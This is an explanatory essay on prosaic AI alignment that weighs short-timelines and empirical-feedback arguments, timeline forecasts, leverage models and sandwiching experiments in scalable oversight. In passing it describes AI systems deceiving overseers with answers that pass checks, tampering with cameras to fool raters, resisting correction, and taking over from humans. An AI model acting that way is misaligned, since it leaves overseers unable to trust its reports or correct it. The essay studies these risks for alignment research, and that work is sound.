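# Short timelines and experimental feedback as separate arguments for prosaic alignment

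## What prosaic alignment is, and why its reasons need separating

Prosaic alignment is the branch of AI alignment research that assumes advanced AI will come from methods much like today's, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Many researchers in this branch study existing AI models, which they can train, test and inspect. They give two reasons. One is that advanced AI may arrive soon, so only work that produces results quickly will help. The other is that researchers can learn from experiments on real models when they are wrong. People often give both reasons together, but the reasons depend on different facts. A researcher who learned that advanced AI was thirty years away would have to give up the first reason but could keep the second.

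### What alignment research tries to do

Alignment researchers aim to build AI systems that try to do what people want. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, wants developers to be able to train models to be helpful and honest, because powerful models that tried to manipulate and deceive people could do great harm. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made modern chatbots possible. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he describes an alignment failure as a case where people try to build an AI that does what they want, but the AI "wasn't even trying to do what we want".

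Misalignment covers only some of what can go wrong with AI. If a criminal asks a model for help with a cyberattack and the model helps, that is misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, gives an example of misalignment in which an AI system offers confident answers that stand up to human checking, although it knows they are wrong. The example also suggests why the problem is hard, since a developer who rewards every answer that passes the check will reward these answers too.

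### What Christiano meant by "prosaic"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. In a 2016 essay, Christiano used the name "prosaic AGI" for AGI that developers might build without discovering anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. They would take existing learning algorithms, add computing power and data, and adjust the details until the system could replicate human behaviour.

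He had a fairly concrete picture in which a large neural network would do the fast part of human thinking, simple mechanisms for memory and attention would supply the rest, and some variant of reinforcement learning (training by reward) would teach the system to act. Christiano (2026) repeats the passage describing this in *Returning to ARC*, the announcement that he is again running the organisation. He points out that he wrote it before the invention of transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and he thinks the whole essay reads as a good description of 2026.

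"Prosaic" leaves room for plenty of invention. Shah and colleagues make nearly the same assumption, which they call "current paradigm continuation". In the paradigm they describe, developers scale up computation and data, use learning and search to turn them into capability, and find more efficient algorithms. A better training method therefore stays within the paradigm, as do the tools and software that developers build around a model. Shah and colleagues say the assumption would be wrong if progress stalled before AI became capable of severe harm, or if a new paradigm replaced the current one. Their evidence against a stall covers about five years, to 2030, partly because they can't make reasonably informed estimates further ahead, and partly because it is hard to plan over much longer periods in such a fast-moving field.

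Researchers can work on prosaic alignment without being sure that AGI will be prosaic. In 2016 Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10 percent, but he still wanted it to be the largest focus of alignment research. One of his several arguments is about timelines, and includes a rough guess that alignment work counts for ten times as much if AI comes within fifteen years. Another argument doesn't depend on timelines. Researchers can't say what they are supposed to align if AGI will need an unknown idea, but if it won't, they can already describe the system roughly and would learn little that they need by waiting for it to be built. Christiano thought the problem was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once AGI existed.

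### The view that theory has to come first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, held a different view. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe its early programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argue that good behaviour in tests is not enough reason to trust a system smarter than its makers, because such a system will find strategies that its makers never imagined.

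Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a 2002 experiment in which two engineers used a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by trial and selection, to produce an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit tracks on the motherboard into a crude radio and amplified the signals of nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that developers need a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Work on the first can begin at once, while the second has to wait until someone has a design.

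Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their model for how such work might go. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe made an intelligent argument that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches a tree of possible moves with backtracking. No computer could search the full tree, but programmers now knew what ideal their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for general intelligence, so they worked on questions such as how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, or how it should reason about mathematical facts it has no time to work out. They expected the answers to help whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or in a hundred.

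MIRI accepted that machine learning might lead to AGI. Its *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning systems, and a plan to spend about half of the institute's research time on it. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), a joint staff text that carries Nate Soares's byline, notes that evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding of what it was doing, and warns that AI developers could do the same. The disagreement with Christiano was about whether such an AGI could be aligned. Soares thought that an AGI built on principles like today's would be too opaque for anyone to align in practice.

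Christiano replied in 2016 that nobody had come close to showing that prosaic AGI is impossible to align. Proving that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every way of solving it, and the existing arguments were far from doing so. He added that strong evidence of impossibility would be valuable, because developers would then know that they could not catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI, and that only coordination could prevent a catastrophe.

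### "Prosaic" does not mean "experimental"

The word "prosaic" describes the kind of AI a researcher assumes, and the research method is a separate choice. Because prosaic alignment is about familiar technology, people easily take it to be a style of research that favors experiments and skips theory. AISafety.info's introductory page *What is prosaic alignment?* gives Christiano's definition correctly, then notes that the assumption often makes such research concrete and empirical. That is a fair description, but it shows how the confusion can start.

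Christiano's own work is the best counterexample. *My research methodology* (2021) describes a routine he can carry out with pen and paper. He thinks up a way of training an AI, then looks for any plausible story in which the AI ends up deceiving its makers and resisting correction. If he finds one, he drops the method or repairs it. Suppose an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In Christiano's story, some plan will tamper with the cameras to show people a pleasing fiction, which they will rate above any real future. He reaches that verdict without running an experiment, yet every method he considers is a familiar kind of machine learning.

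The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still works in this spirit. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that reads the weights of a simple neural network (the numbers that fix its behaviour) and estimates the network's average output without running it on sample inputs. Averaged over random settings of the weights, the algorithm beats the usual approach of running many samples. Trained networks are far harder, and ARC has no general solution for them. ARC hopes to estimate how often a powerful model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never yet done so. This work is theoretical, because researchers check it mainly by proof and argument, but it is also prosaic by the 2016 definition. Christiano now calls it a backup in case "more prosaic methods" fail, using "prosaic" to mean the methods that most of the field already uses.

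The research programme that MIRI began in 2017 is the opposite case, because it was experimental but far from prosaic. It involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, and infrastructure for repeating the process quickly. It was far from prosaic because one of its main aims was to find a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure of small repeated corrections by which developers train nearly all present systems.

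### Timelines, takeoff speed and research cycle

Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive, such as "AGI by 2030." Short timelines are about five years or less, and longer ones are ten years or more.

Takeoff speed is how fast capability grows once AGI is near. Two worlds could both reach AGI in 2040 but have very different takeoff speeds. In one, AI systems improve over the next decade at roughly the pace people are used to. In the other, AI takes over AI research and produces systems far beyond any human within months. Christiano treats timelines and takeoff speed separately in Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*, from September 2026. He forecasts that AI research will be fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years, and says that a rapid "intelligence explosion" could follow whenever that happens. Someone could think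 AGI is decades away and still worry that there will be almost no time to react when it arrives.

The research cycle is the time from proposing an idea to learning whether it was wrong. MIRI began trying to replace gradient descent in 2017. About three years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the attempt had largely failed, though he could not tell whether the fault lay in the theory, the execution or the difficulty of the subject. MIRI stopped partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Timelines and research cycles therefore interact, since a three-year cycle allows ten attempts in thirty years but only one attempt in four years. They are still different quantities, and a short cycle doesn't require experiments. The Alignment Research Center defends its paper-and-pencil method by saying that it can consider many ideas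 quickly, but admits that the method may miss solutions that depend on how real models happen to be structured.

### The two arguments, and a choice between two projects

The short-timelines argument is that AGI may arrive within a few years, and alignment work that takes longer than that to become useful will come too late. On this view, researchers should study present systems, where they can apply results almost immediately.

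The empirical-feedback argument starts from a different premise, that researchers' ideas about alignment are often wrong in ways that thinking alone does not reveal. Researchers should therefore study present systems, because experiments show which ideas fail.

Both arguments depend on the continuity premise, the claim that the systems that matter will resemble present ones closely enough for today's findings to apply. They are otherwise independent, and Shah and colleagues draw different conclusions from each. Because powerful AI may come by 2030, they prefer safety measures that developers can easily add to the current training process. Because they expect no sudden jumps in capability, they plan to test their approach repeatedly as models improve. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, is quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* making the second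 point without mentioning a date: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models".

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects and picks the first. The first is to train small language models to hide a known flaw and see which detection methods find it, with results every few months. The second is to develop a mathematical theory of how neural networks behave in unfamiliar situations. She expects the theory to take ten years and to offer few checks along the way. She also thinks there is an 80 percent chance of AGI within those ten years, which leaves the theory a 20 percent chance of being ready in time.

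Then new evidence persuades her that the chance of AGI within ten years is only 20 percent, so the theory now has a four-in-five chance of being ready in time. If she chose the experiments because of the deadline, she has lost most of her reason for them and should reconsider the theory. If she chose them because she was afraid of spending ten years on a mistake, her reason still holds, since she could waste the decade just as easily with AGI due in 2060. A researcher who doesn't know which reason is hers won't know how to respond to the news. Conversely, if a colleague found a way to check the theory every month, her fear of a wasted decade would shrink, but with AGI four years away the theory would still come too late.

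In 2026, Christiano made a choice that a simple reading of the short-timelines argument would advise against. He told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Yet he has passed up other urgent work to lead a theoretical project that he thinks has about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He explains in *Returning to ARC* that if the usual methods break down, people will be too busy with emergencies to invent new ones from scratch, so someone should do the thinking in advance. He also thinks that if ARC's bet is a bad one, there is a significant probability that he will know within six to twelve months. He thinks most alignment researchers should be building a scientific understanding of how models behave,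 but he would not bet that watching today's methods fail will show anyone how to fix them.

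## The short-timelines argument, premise by premise

A near deadline doesn't by itself tell anyone what to work on, as Christiano's choice of theory in 2026 suggests. To get from the deadline to the advice that researchers should study present systems, the short-timelines argument needs four premises:

1. AGI may well arrive soon.
2. If it arrives soon, developers will have built it with present methods.
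3. Alignment work has more leverage if AGI arrives soon, meaning that an hour of it does more good than it would if AGI arrived late.
4. Work on present systems can pay off before an early AGI arrives, and rival kinds of work cannot.

Without the first premise there is no deadline, and without the second, today's models may be the wrong thing to study even if there is one. A researcher who rejects the third should give the early scenario attention only in proportion to its probability, so if she thinks it unlikely she should plan mostly for later dates. If she rejects the fourth, she may care a great deal about the early scenario but respond in another way, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development.

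None of the four premises involves experiments. Present systems come into the argument only because researchers can finish work on them, and developers can use that work, in a short time. Suppose a mathematician could prove a theorem next month that developers could use to remove deception from a model by editing its weights. Someone persuaded only by the short-timelines argument would have as much reason to support her as to support a team running experiments.

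### How soon AGI may arrive

Forecasters in 2026 disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen events that people may mean by "timelines", including the day AI takes over AI research, the last moment when human decisions can change the outcome, and the death of everyone. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 without ever expecting everyone to die.

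The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. The institute asked when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition: a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

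The panelists gave those dates on the assumption that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance and, supposing it happens, a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. These figures are rough, since the medians for two questions need not come from the same person, but they show that the experts' unconditional median is later than 2050.

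Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a shorter timeline. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives 2040 as Erdil's median for "full automation", without saying exactly what has to be automated. Erdil seems to have moved his forecast earlier, since the opening section of a 2025 episode of Patel's podcast, with Erdil as one of two guests, is headed "AGI will take another 3 decades".

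A median of 2040 also allows for a much earlier date. Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years, in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better systems, and the cycle continues until AI is more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil attributes most of the gap to disagreement over how far AI researchers could get with a fixed amount of computing power. He thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that they could get very far.

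Kokotajlo's group also forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Automating all white-collar work is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute asked about, so definitions alone can't explain why one group is thinking of 2027 and the other of 2050.

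Timing explains some of it. Lifland and colleagues give the most weight to a November report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. The institute's panel answered six months before that report. There is also weak evidence that the panel underestimated near-term progress. Its median forecasts were that by the end of 2026, the longest software task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability would be between three and four hours long, but a model had already passed the three-hour mark before the survey closed.

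Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind in the autumn. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He accepts that AI has not yet shown it can ask deep new questions. But he thinks AI companies have little need for that, because they will take any training recipe that works, and a tireless search through combinations of known ideas should find many.

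The weak point in Patel's analogy is that testing a training recipe takes a lot of computing power, while checking a proof takes very little. Christiano, who also expects machine learning to follow mathematics, concedes in BetaKit's report of his second lecture that machine learning is "messier" and more limited by computing power.

Christiano himself warns of a high risk of takeover within three years, which is a different event again. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the transcript of his Hinton Lectures, Christiano (2026) describes a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people who tried to stop them as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He declined to settle on a number, though he compared the risk to a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In September,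 according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three.

A forecast of takeover also implies a minimum probability for AGI, because powerful AI must be at least as likely to arrive as it is to arrive and take over. For arrival alone, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel as saying that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year.

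Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a sceptical case by comparing the forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real task that models completed with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail than OpenAI, while METR's estimate comes from private data at Anthropic. The two sides are therefore looking largely at different companies, and each could be right about the one it examined. The economics blog noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises a further sceptical argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that each unit of AI progress costs more research money than the last.

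So the premise that AGI may well arrive soon is fairly safe. Even Erdil, one of the better-known sceptics of an imminent intelligence explosion, gives it a probability too high to dismiss. People still disagree about whether the chance of an early arrival is nearer 10 or 60 percent, and how much that difference matters depends on leverage.

### Whether an early AGI would use present methods

If AGI arrives in two years, developers have little time to discover a new paradigm, turn it into a product and scale it up. Christiano made this point in 2016, when he wrote that prosaic AGI was much more probable if powerful AI came relatively soon. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes a similar view. It argues that if AGI arrives in 2027, one of the current leading companies would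 probably build the decisive systems, whereas AGI in 2035 might follow a slump in which the present paradigm had reached its limits.

The argument depends on calendar time being a measure of how much research can happen, but an intelligence explosion would fit far more research into the same time. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does the research, limitations of current systems such as their inefficient use of data "will melt away relatively quickly". If developers automated AI research at the end of 2027 and the AI researchers then made ten years of progress in six months, the resulting system would arrive in mid-2028. It would be ten years of research ahead of the systems of 2027, the same gap as between those systems and the ones from 2017, when the transformer appeared.

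It therefore matters which system researchers are trying to align. If the first AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027, it will almost certainly be built with present methods, but its successors may not be. A researcher who accepts both points can still study present systems, but her target should be the early automated researchers, in the hope that they will help align their successors. Even for these early systems, the premise covers only how developers will build them. The continuity premise is a stronger claim, because two models trained in the same way can behave differently.

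### Christiano's tenfold guess

In 2016, Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work counts for about ten times as much if AI comes within fifteen years. He used a simple heuristic based on diminishing returns. An extra hour adds to a smaller total if AI comes early, because fewer people will have worked on alignment for fewer years. If AI comes late, thousands of researchers may have worked on the same problems, and someone else would probably have made the same discoveries.

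Christiano gave no derivation, but a toy model produces numbers of about the right size. If every doubling of the total work done before AGI adds the same amount of safety, the value of one extra hour is inversely proportional to that total. The multiplier is then the total work done if AGI comes late divided by the total if it comes early. If early means fifteen years and late means thirty, the multiplier is 2 for a field that stays the same size. If the field grows at a yearly rate *g*, the multiplier is 1 + (1 + *g*)^15, which is about 5 for growth of 10 percent a year, 10 for 16 percent, and 29 for 25 percent. Forethought puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, at 10 to 25 percent a year. A guess of ten is reasonable on those figures, but most of it comes from the growth of the field and little from the extra years.

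The effect on a decision is easy to work out. Call the chance of early arrival *p* and the multiplier *m*, and count an hour of work as worth 1 if AGI comes late and *m* if it comes early. The early scenario's share of the expected value is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

With a 30 percent chance of early arrival and a multiplier of 10, the early scenario contributes 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the late one 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The early scenario's share of the total is 3 / 3.7, or 81 percent. If the multiplier is only 1.5, the early scenario contributes 0.45, and its share falls to 0.45 / 1.15, or 39 percent. The multiplier has to exceed about 2.3 before the early scenario accounts for more than half.

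| Chance of early arrival | Early share, multiplier 1.5 | Early share, multiplier 3 | Early share, multiplier 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 53% |
| 30% | 39% | 56% | 81% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |
| 70% | 78% | 88% | 96% |

Leverage matters most to people who think early arrival is unlikely. Someone with Kokotajlo's forecasts would concentrate on the early scenario whatever the multiplier, because they think that scenario is probable. Someone who gives early arrival only a 10 percent chance, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might suggest, would have a reason to concentrate on it only if they believed the multiplier was close to Christiano's guess of ten. In 2016, when hardly anyone expected AGI within a few years, the argument depended heavily on that guess.

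The sum assumes that the project will be finished and usable in both scenarios. A theory that takes ten years to develop contributes nothing if AGI comes in three, no matter how large the multiplier is.

### Forethought's analysis of leverage

Forethought compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027 (short timelines), of 2035 (medium) or of 2045 (long). Only the first falls within Christiano's fifteen years, which run to 2031. Forethought also considers a factor that his guess leaves out, the value of a future without AI takeover. It calculates the leverage of work to prevent takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by this value, because preventing takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good.

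To estimate that value, two people, called Mia and Will in the note, each multiplied four probabilities for each date. These are the probabilities that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe wrecks civilisation, that enough of those in power have good enough values, and that people avoid grave mistakes in reflecting on their values or reconciling them. Mia gets 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while Will gets 0.044 and 0.068. They disagree by a factor of four or five about how good the future will be, but agree fairly well on the ratio between the values for the two dates. The future is worth 29 percent more on medium timelines by Mia's estimates and 54 percent more by Will's, which Forethought rounds to 30 to 50 percent.

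The value is lower on short timelines mainly because of the risk that a sudden jump in capability lets a few people seize power. It falls again on long timelines, mainly because Forethought expects authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence. Mia and Will don't put much trust in the result, and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made short timelines come out best. They think their main contribution is the reminder that the calculation should include the value of the future.

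This correction is small compared with a multiplier of 10. Dividing 10 by 1.29 or 1.54 gives about 7.8 or 6.5. If the chance of early arrival is 30 percent, the early share falls only from 81 percent to about 75 percent.

The choice of dates weakens the argument more. Christiano was comparing a young field's first fifteen years with everything afterwards, while a researcher in 2026 may be comparing 2027 with 2035. If the total stock of alignment work grows by 10 to 25 percent a year, it will be between 2.1 and 6 times as large after eight years. In the toy model that ratio is the new multiplier, and correcting for the value of the future lowers it to between 1.4 and 4.6. With a 30 percent chance of early arrival, the early share is then between 37 percent and about two-thirds. These figures are not estimates of real leverage, but they do suggest that a researcher can't reuse the tenfold guess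 from 2016 without recalculating it.

For work against takeover, Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should focus on the shorter timelines. By Will's numbers, someone who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for that focus to be the better choice, and Forethought thinks such people may well be able to. It advises funders, however, to plan for dates nearer 2035. In a short scenario, skilled people are scarce, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well with so little time to start projects and train staff. A slower transition might also let funders pay for large numbers of automated researchers that humans could still control.

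Diminishing returns help to explain why the advice differs between researchers and funders. As the field grows, an hour of a researcher's work becomes a smaller share of the total, so diminishing returns favour the early date. A funder can invest a dollar and spend it later. If the dollar grows as fast as the field, it buys the same share of the total work in 2035 as in 2027, and diminishing returns no longer favour the early date. The higher value of the future on medium timelines then favours waiting. Researchers can do something similar by training other people, so the case for the early scenario is strongest for those who do the work themselves.

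Forethought tentatively advises people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, to plan for dates like 2045. Their work matters only if humans avoid a takeover, and Forethought thinks humans are more likely to avoid one on longer timelines.

### Whether the work can pay off in time

A research result helps only if it reaches the people who train the decisive model and they use it before the model is out of anyone's control. Work on present systems has an advantage here, since a company can try a new detection method on the model it is training this month. But the advantage shrinks as the deadline approaches. If two years remain, a team can find a problem, test several fixes and persuade a company to adopt one. With six months left, it may only have time to apply existing techniques, and Forethought lists detailed plans for using "shovel-ready" techniques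 among the most valuable things on short timelines.

This affects newcomers most. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez urges listeners to change careers at once because next year could be the last in which most people can make a difference. She is applying the leverage premise to career choice, and her conclusion may be right for someone who already has useful skills. But a listener who needs eighteen months to become a competent alignment researcher would miss that deadline.

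The premise is also that rival kinds of work can't produce useful results in time. Slow theoretical programmes are the usual example, and MIRI gave up its search for a replacement for gradient descent partly for this reason. But there are exceptions. Christiano gives his theoretical project some chance of finishing in time, and AI systems may soon be able to do much of the theoretical work.

Political work to slow AI down is an alternative that is harder to dismiss. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes. He concludes that the most promising work for non-technical people, and plausibly for many technical people, is pressing AI companies, California or the federal government for a pause or a much slower pace within six to twelve months. He favours technical researchers measuring how far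 AI has automated AI research and gathering evidence of risk, both of which would help support a pause. He still wants some people to work on alignment and control, especially of the early automated researchers, in case there is no pause.

In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and other MIRI staff write that they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They accept short timelines about as readily as anyone who runs experiments on language models. But they think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would probably kill everyone, so they call for an aggressive policy response.

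A successful pause would also delay AGI. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, so a researcher who expects governments to impose a long delay should expect AGI later than they do. She might then have time for the slow theoretical work that the original date ruled out. A researcher who is good at training and testing models but has no influence over governments or companies can't change when AGI arrives, and work on present systems may still be the most useful thing she can finish before then.

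## The empirical-feedback argument, premise by premise

A long pause in AI development would give alignment researchers more time, but extra time doesn't help people who are pursuing a mistaken idea and have no way of finding out. The empirical-feedback argument is about that problem. It has four premises:

1. Alignment researchers will make serious mistakes, and will often miss them unless they check their ideas against reality.
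2. Experiments on present systems give them such a check.
3. What they learn from present systems will still hold for the later systems that matter.
4. Other ways of doing alignment research lack an equally good check.

None of these premises mentions a date, although findings from today's models are less likely to hold across a longer gap.

If researchers rarely made mistakes, careful thought would be enough. If experiments were a poor check, they would only give false confidence. If findings didn't transfer, researchers would learn a lot about the wrong systems. And if theorists had an equally good check, there would be no reason to prefer experiments.

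A simple calculation shows how much testing can help. Suppose a plan for aligning a model depends on ten ideas, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. If nobody tests them, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Now suppose researchers test each idea and replace any that fails, and right ideas always pass. If the tests catch half of the wrong ideas, an idea that passes is right with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 89 percent, and the chance that all ten are right rises to 31 percent. If the tests catch nine in ten wrong ideas, it rises to 78 percent.

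So even a mediocre test can be very useful. But the calculation assumes tests miss wrong ideas at random. If every test misses the same kind of mistake, those mistakes will survive however many tests researchers run.

### Anthropic's case for experiments

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the argument in nearly this form. Anthropic believes rapid progress in science and engineering is hard without close contact with the thing under study, and that researchers usually need some "ground truth" to test their ideas against repeatedly. In AI safety, that mostly means training and evaluating models. Anthropic thinks there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies for anyone to explore them "from the armchair alone". A theorist could easily spend years on a problem that never arises, or overlook a large one that does. Anthropic still sees a place for theory, and thinks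 good experiments often improve it.

The same document predicts that AI could begin to have an enormous impact within a decade, but the case for experiments doesn't rely on that prediction. Anthropic separately says that safety research should reach real products as quickly as possible. A reader who expects slow progress could set aside that point and still accept the rest of the argument.

Anthropic also admits that empiricism alone doesn't require the largest models, because researchers could conceivably do all the useful experiments on small ones. It therefore gives separate reasons for using large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and failures change as models grow. And if large models turn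 out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects only work on them to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

These reasons create a difficulty for the rest of the argument. Anthropic says that large models differ in kind from small ones, partly because of sudden, unpredictable changes. If so, AGI may differ from today's models in the same way, and today's findings may not transfer to it. Studying how models change with size helps less with sudden changes than with gradual trends.

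Anthropic also acknowledges that safety research on the largest models could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. Because the company sells the models it studies, its case for building them deserves more suspicion than its case for experiments.

### Practising on models that know more than their supervisors

Researchers eventually want to supervise AI systems that know more than any human. No such system existed in 2021, when Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed practising on "narrowly superhuman" models. She meant models with the potential to outperform a particular group of people at a particular task.

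Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of medical writing, and she thought it could perhaps give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text, so its answers tended to resemble what a random internet user might write. The challenge was to get the model to give its best advice, and to recognise that advice, when the model had more medical knowledge than the people overseeing it.

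Cotra's design, called sandwiching, uses a model that is more capable at a task than one group of people and less capable than another. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) explains how this would work for medical advice. People without medical training try to make the model give only sound advice. They can question it, compare its answers or train it further, but they can't consult a clinician or any medical literature. Once the non-experts are convinced that the model is reliable, clinicians review its advice and compare it with that of a model trained under expert supervision. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the method of supervision and start again.

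The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in if AI comes to know more than any human. No one will then be able to do what the clinicians can do now, which is catch mistakes before anyone acts on bad advice. The goal is a method reliable enough that the non-experts succeed on the first attempt without the clinicians' verdict.

Cotra expected this practice to expose early forms of dangerous behaviour while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers had time to study them. She thought the practical know-how would be especially valuable if timelines were short, but her basic case was that people get better at difficult engineering by building and improving prototypes. Her projects also didn't require larger models, because she wanted researchers to make better use of existing models' abilities and didn't count making a model bigger as a way of doing that.

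Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from specialised exams and the other about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. The participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

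This was a small trial of whether such experiments are feasible. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group who did better unaided than the model. On the exam questions, for example, the excluded participant scored 84 percent unaided, while the others scored 57 percent. The exclusions make sense because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but they leave only four people per task. The trial also didn't test whether non-experts could train a model to be reliable by itself.

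Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software, where people who can't write or check code describe a program they want and a model produces it. According to the paper, even experts need a lot of effort to judge a complete program, and they can easily mistake a coding error for a failure to understand what the user wanted. An expert's verdict is useful feedback only if it distinguishes between these two kinds of failure.

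### What MIRI's researchers thought of Cotra's plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was one of two MIRI researchers who commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. He agreed that researchers would be better off meeting serious problems early and that most ideas fail, remarking that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. Cotra eventually described his view of her plan as "cautious relative optimism", and he endorsed the description.

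He was mainly concerned that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking, or how to make it apply its medical knowledge. He thought everyone would die if AI became superhuman while researchers were still that ignorant. He was therefore more hopeful about trying to find the knowledge inside the model than about applying rewards and corrections from outside.

Yudkowsky saw sandwiching as a test of whether a system can avoid fooling gullible people when less gullible people are available to check. His conditions were that the system must be too weak to fool the checkers and must not anticipate that they exist, and that the researchers must not try too many times. Each time the researchers see the checkers' verdict and adjust their method, they risk ending up with one that suits those particular checkers and fails elsewhere.

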